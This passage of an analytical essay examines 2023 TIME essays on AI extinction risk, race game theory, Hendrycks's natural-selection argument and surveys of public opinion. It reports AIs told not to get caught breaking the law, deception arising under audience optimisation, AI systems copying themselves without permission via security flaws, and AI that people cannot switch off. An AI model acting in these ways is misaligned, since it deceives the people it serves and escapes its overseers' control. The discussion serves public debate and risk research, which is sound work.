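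Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, was more pessimistic. He wanted to explain why the United States and China are speeding up while admitting that AGI could be catastrophic, when standard financial theory says investors facing this much uncertainty should wait. Let π be the chance that AGI turns out safe, *V* its value, *D* the cost of ruin and *I* the cost of building it. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

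- for the side that deploys first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the side that waits, −(1 − π)*D*

The harm from ruin, *D*, is the same whether or not a state goes first, so it cancels when the state compares the two options. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however terrible ruin would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which states rush even though they expect to lose overall. He also thinks a smaller disaster would not slow them down, since it would only raise their estimate of *D*.

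For the same reason, the 90% threshold in Grace's game does not change. Tan compares going first with letting a rival go first, and he is right about that comparison. A treaty would aim for neither side to deploy, and then how bad ruin would be matters again.

Tan also put the "someone less responsible" argument into his model. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, it has an extra incentive to go first, equal to *D* times the difference in safety. The people most afraid of extinction would then have the most reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. According to Tan, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have justified their companies in roughly this way.

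Grace argued in 2022 that a developer can have reason not to race, because its safety research can help a rival too. In her example, AGI that nobody has aligned has a 7% chance of causing doom. One side puts all its effort into speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. If the other side puts all its effort into safety, it gives up its 50% chance of winning, and only half of its safety work helps the rival. Grace found that it should still choose safety, because the risk of doom is 7% if both sides race, whoever wins, and the safety work cuts that risk roughly in half. But this result depends on the rival using the research. If the rival ignored it, the other side would have given up its chance of winning without reducing the risk.

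Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the payoffs. He would instead make developers liable for a catastrophe or have the winner share the prize. Liability looks weak against extinction because, under his equations, a developer in a winner-takes-all race must bear a cost as large as the whole catastrophe, and no company could set aside that much money in advance. Sharing works better in theory, since a side that will get half the prize anyway has no reason to go first. It would make the contest more like Grace's ice analogy, in which there are riches for everyone on the far shore, but a state would have to believe that the winner would keep its promise to share.

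### People are racing anyway

An obvious objection to Grace is that companies and governments say they are in a race and act like it. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

In April 2026 Grace replied that developers can be racing without having good reason to race. People who compete fiercely at chess have chosen a bad strategy if all the prizes are for checkers. She compared AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. She argued that a city should not pull in the biggest horse just because other cities are pulling in theirs.

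Grace is right that behaviour alone doesn't show what the incentives are. But the people racing aren't necessarily confused. They may put the risk lower than she does, or expect to gain more from winning than the public would, as she had suggested in TIME. In a coordination game, they may also be racing because everyone else is. That would be a reasonable response to a bad situation, and telling them that everyone could slow down would not help much without some assurance that the others will.

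Arbel and Tokson think a lead is worth less than competitors assume, because AI development has no end point and knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. They admit that a few technologies, such as stealth aircraft, have given countries a lead lasting decades, and that AI able to improve itself might do the same, but they doubt it would because they expect the supply of chips and electricity to limit it. If they are right, the case for mutual restraint is stronger. But a small lead could be decisive if there is an intelligence explosion of the kind Tegmark expects.

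### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hendrycks described a gradual loss of control in which no single step is obviously dangerous. In his scenario, a chief executive gives an AI assistant simple jobs, such as drafting emails and suggesting purchases. It does them well, so the executive gives it control of the inbox and then access to the bank account. After months without an error, the executive checks its work less. Later the AI plans marketing campaigns and designs products, and companies that delegate less to AI fall behind. Eventually AI runs the economy, and people realise too late that they have lost control. Hendrycks expected countries to face the same pressures.

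Hendrycks used evolutionary theory to predict what these AI systems would be like. The biologist Richard Lewontin proposed that natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, pass on their characteristics, and spread more if they are fitter. AI seems to meet these conditions, since developers make many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. His example was recommendation algorithms. Social media companies kept the versions that hooked users and dropped the others, and platforms that refused to compete this way lost out.

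This worried him for three reasons:

- Developers already steer AI systems that they don't fully understand, and selection makes the systems still harder to control.
- Evolution tends to produce selfish behaviour, even in things that have no feelings or malice.
- People will come to depend on AI systems that they are unlikely to turn off, and the ones that are easy to turn off will die out.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, explained how selfishness might spread among AIs. In his example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will sometimes profit from them, so other companies copy it. He argued that even if some developers build AI that cares about people, less scrupulous systems will outcompete it.

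Besides the regulation and research funding he called for in TIME, Hendrycks suggested carefully designing AI systems' motivations, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly, to cover any behaviour that helps an AI spread at people's expense, including doing a job that a person used to do. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the term also covers an AI that helps people build cleverer systems that are harder to understand. Such behaviour may be harmful, but it doesn't show that an AI would seize power or resist being switched off.

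### Do buyers select selfish AI or obedient AI?

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, pointed out that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. Selection tends to favour selfishness when nobody directs it. With AI, companies decide what to build and release, and customers and regulators influence those decisions.

They add that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers care about it, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. They don't claim that AI bred by humans must be safe, since an army could breed it to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision would be very dangerous.

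The comparison with dogs is a good answer to the claim that selection must produce selfish AI. The airline example is less reassuring, because a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, whereas a company may never notice that its AI is deceiving people and may profit from the deception.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested something close to this. They trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience, another language model playing 20 characters, would prefer. With each of two training methods, harmful content such as false product claims or disinformation became more common in nine of ten comparisons. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other.

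In most cases the increases were small in absolute terms, and none of this shows that the models wanted to survive or gain power. But selecting the messages the audience liked also increased deception, even though nobody intended that and El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. People chose the trained model's sales pitches 56% of the time. So selection by buyers can favour dishonesty when buyers can't check what they are told.

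Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that AI companies select against deception, because they retrain models that behave deceptively. That works only for deception they catch. *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), makes a similar point about breeding AI systems. Developers have to judge a complex system by its behaviour, so their tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. The reply also cites research in which AI systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves to other machines without permission. Such copying isn't evolution yet, but it is one requirement for uncontrolled evolution.

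The evidence so far suggests that buyers and regulators mostly select for AI that is useful and appears obedient. Hendrycks has not shown that this selection will make AI selfish. But his story about the chief executive doesn't depend on selfish AI, because the company could become unable to run without the assistant even if the assistant obeyed every instruction.

### Where Grace and Hendrycks disagree

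Hendrycks thinks companies that refuse to hand power to AI would be unable to compete. Grace thinks economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. She points out that countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement, and that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines for decades although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also notes that if only fear of China keeps America from slowing down, China is in a very good position to propose that both slow down.

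Grace's examples show that people can hold back a valuable technology, but they are less convincing for AI because it already attracts so much money. By Hendrycks's figures, corporate investment in AI grew from $12.7 billion in 2015 to $93.5 billion in 2021.

Grace and Hendrycks were also writing about different decisions. Grace's argument works best when someone is about to build a system that might kill everyone, including its builder. Letting an AI answer emails carries no such risk and saves money immediately. Each company gains by doing it whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer to keep people in charge, which makes this an arms race in the game-theory sense. Self-interest might stop a developer from building a machine it expects to be fatal, but it will not stop thousands of companies from handing over control a little at a time. Governments would need rules that bind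 all the competitors at once to prevent that.

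## What did publication in TIME do for these arguments?

Rules that bind every competitor need political support, and governments rarely act on a danger that few people have heard of. Tegmark compared superintelligence to an approaching asteroid and wrote that the first step towards deflecting it was to start a broad conversation about it. He complained that mainstream media avoided the subject, with rare exceptions, and the exception he linked to was Yudkowsky's essay in TIME.

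He was exaggerating. In the same month, Barten's Existential Risk Observatory tested how people reacted to items about AI and extinction from The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Fox News as well as TIME. But TIME did let people who believed the argument make it themselves, in six essays over five months.

### Opinion pages and a cover

TIME's website labels Tegmark's essay as opinion. A "Read More" line near the top links to Yudkowsky's essay under a different headline, "The Only Way to Deal with the Threat from AI". Grace's essay also linked to it, so TIME pointed readers of two fairly moderate essays to the most extreme one.

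Hendrycks's essay also appeared in print, as *Survival of the Fittest* (Hendrycks, 2023), in the 12 June issue that carried Bremmer's. Grace's may have appeared only online. A newsstand listing for TIME's *June 12, 2023* issue mentions Hendrycks and not Grace, but it lists only two articles, so her absence proves little. Her organisation, AI Impacts (2023), told newsletter subscribers about the essay without mentioning a print version.

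The cover of that issue read "The End of Humanity", with a glowing A and I in the last word and, in smaller type, the question of how real the risk was. TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News* described a hostile reception on Twitter. One user called the cover inaccurate and dangerous, another complained about "tech doomers", and a third recalled TIME's old cover about the Y2K computer bug. A handful of tweets is poor evidence of what most readers thought. Still, the critics had a point about the cover's emphasis, because Bremmer's essay inside did not list extinction among the risks.

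TheWrap put TIME's 2022 circulation at about 1.35 million, which is at most roughly one copy for every 250 Americans. The essays probably depended more on online readers, and on journalists and officials who repeated their arguments.

### How close was TIME to the authors?

TIME does not seem to have explained publicly how it commissioned the essays, but its newsroom was already interested in AI before the open letters. Early in 2023, Chow and Perrigo (2023) asked in *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything* whether technology companies were repeating old mistakes. They told TIME's email subscribers that the editor-in-chief, Edward Felsenthal, had asked for the story, and he put it on the cover. Grace attacked the headline's arms race comparison in the same magazine three months later, so TIME was not promoting a single view.

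TIME was less careful about telling readers what the authors had at stake. Tegmark's essay defended the six-month pause without mentioning that his own institute had proposed it, an omission TIME's editors could have fixed with one sentence. Hendrycks opened his essay by attributing the extinction statement to a broad coalition of AI experts. This described the signatories fairly, but he didn't add at that point that his own centre had issued the statement.

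In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critic of technology journalism complained that reporters rarely examined how effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, had funded and promoted warnings of AI doom. The complaint was about the press in general, and TIME's visible omissions were smaller.

TIME put Tegmark on its first TIME100 AI list, in September 2023, and Grace on the 2024 list, according to Grace's *Media* page. Its profile of Tegmark credited the pause letter with helping to raise public awareness of AI safety, though it also mentioned a controversy at his institute that January. In the interview he again chose *Don't Look Up* as the best picture of where AI was heading. TIME's editors clearly took Tegmark and Grace seriously, but listing them as influential doesn't show that the editors agreed with them.

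The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), published a week after the extinction statement, suggested that journalists might have to get used to covering AI as an existential question, because experts were debating whether it was one. It also quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought people in the industry were warning of a monster to distract everyone from data theft, bias and wasted energy. Her charge fits the executives who signed the statement better than it fits TIME's essayists. None of the essayists ran an AI company, and several wanted governments to stop the companies' most ambitious work.

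### From the magazine to the White House

Yudkowsky's essay came up at a White House press briefing within a day. On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he then mentioned an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who believed that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good.

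People in the room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre. Doocy said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She replied that the administration had a comprehensive process in place, and pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October. The blueprint has principles on safe systems, discrimination, privacy, explanations and access to a human alternative, but does not address the claim about extinction.

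Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* confirmed that Doocy was quoting Yudkowsky's essay. Fox also asked the National Security Council for comment and had received none after more than 24 hours. The exchange at the briefing shows that the essay could quickly bring an alarming sentence to the government's attention. It did much less to advance the essay's proposal, since nobody there discussed a treaty, limits on computing power or how to enforce either.

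In *I Challenged Don't Look Up's Screenwriter*, Shapira later cut a clip of the exchange into an interview with David Sirota, who helped create the film. Sirota said the Trump administration's attempts to deregulate AI made him feel that he was living inside the film, but added that he was not a doomer.

Tegmark's essay attracted more conventional coverage. Harrison Dupré summarised it at length on the technology site Futurism, in *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to “Don’t Look Up”*. She was unconvinced by his reply to people who doubt that AGI is coming, and thought that a Microsoft paper he cited, which claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, read more like marketing than research. Yet she noted that many experts agreed with his call to slow down, whether or not AGI was close.

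### What did the safety community make of them?

People already worried about AI argued about whether the essays were good outreach. On the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers feared that Yudkowsky's talk of airstrikes would alienate the public and make everyone else in the field look like Luddites. Others expected ordinary readers to find his essay frightening but sensible. One worried that if several years passed without a disaster, people might ignore the next warning.

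Tegmark's essay caused less trouble. A forum post, *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, called it one of the best pieces to send to newcomers because the asteroid analogy made the danger easy to grasp. The post noted that Yudkowsky and Tegmark had each appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast and written for TIME, and suggested putting more people through the same "pipeline". The post apparently treated TIME as a useful channel for these arguments, but it does not show that the magazine had agreed to that role.

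Another reader wanted statistics on whether such articles worked. Barten's Observatory had begun to collect some a few months earlier.

### Did the essays change readers' minds?

In its first study, the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands and showed each person one of ten articles or videos about AI and extinction. Before and after, participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the chance that AI would do so. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Afterwards, about 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up.

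The second study, in April 2023, included two of the TIME essays. The Observatory tested seven items on 350 Americans, 50 per item, and added a question about how concerned they were.

| Item | Rise in average estimate of AI extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 |
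| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |

After reading Yudkowsky's essay, 48% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, compared with 52% for The Economist and around 30% for each Fox item. The Observatory suggested that people respond more to outlets they trust. More than 80% of the relevant participants had some trust in TIME, compared with roughly 58% for Fox. But trust in the outlet cannot explain why one TIME essay raised the average estimate almost three times as much as the other. The difference might be due to Yudkowsky's blunter prediction, or to chance, since each essay had only 50 readers.

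The Observatory was testing an essay by its own director, but there is little reason to suspect the Observatory tilted the results in his favour, since his essay did comparatively badly. A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. People who have just read an article about AI killing everyone can easily guess the purpose of the questions that follow, and the Observatory did not survey them again later to see whether their answers had lasted. A commenter also warned that participants on Prolific, the platform it used, are more liberal and better educated than the public.

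A later survey suggests that people new to the subject are the easiest to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the Harvard audience's answers before and after a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky later wrote with Nate Soares. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. This audience is unlike the general public, but a general magazine also reaches many newcomers. The newcomers in the survey may have changed their minds because the argument is good, or because they hadn't yet heard the replies.

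### Did the wider public notice?

The Existential Risk Observatory has also tracked how many Americans name AI as an extinction risk without prompting. It asks roughly 300 people on Prolific to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* puts the share at 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026.

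The Existential Risk Observatory calls the method behind these numbers rough and admits that some participants do not take the questions seriously. One critic pointed out that someone can rank AI third and still think extinction very unlikely. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked a similar question and estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

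The timing of the increases suggests that TIME contributed little to them. The essays by Grace and Hendrycks, the June cover, the extinction statement and a great deal of other coverage all appeared between April 2023 and April 2024. The share rose by three points over that year, which could easily be chance with samples this small. The Observatory thinks ChatGPT may explain the earlier increase, and attributes the latest one to faster progress in AI and a summer of widely reported incidents in which AI systems went rogue. The surveys can't separate TIME's effect from these other influences. If the essays did change public opinion, the change was too small or too slow for these surveys to detect.

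### Does fear of extinction make people act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people who accept that AI might kill everyone usually still do nothing about it. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

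They offered three explanations: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and have experienced nothing that resembles an AI takeover. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

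Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the answer, because they work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and want to build a public movement for AI regulation. But they also believe in the extinction risk and say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they were reporting that the message that had persuaded them did not persuade others. The main limit is that the method only ranks messages against each other. Some theme had to come last, and the test cannot show whether that theme's messages moved people a little or not at all.

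A larger British trial had a similar result. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. A forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, gives the scores on an index out of 100, with environmental harms at 100, job losses at 58 and human extinction at 14. Extinction did worst in both studies, but the best message differed because the American test did not include environmental harm.

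Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about nearer harms, so campaigners need not choose between the two. Extinction warnings may also work better on politicians than on the public. According to the same post, three people at the campaign group ControlAI used them to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Tests of petitions and slogans don't measure influence on politicians, which may be the kind of influence a magazine essay is best placed to have.
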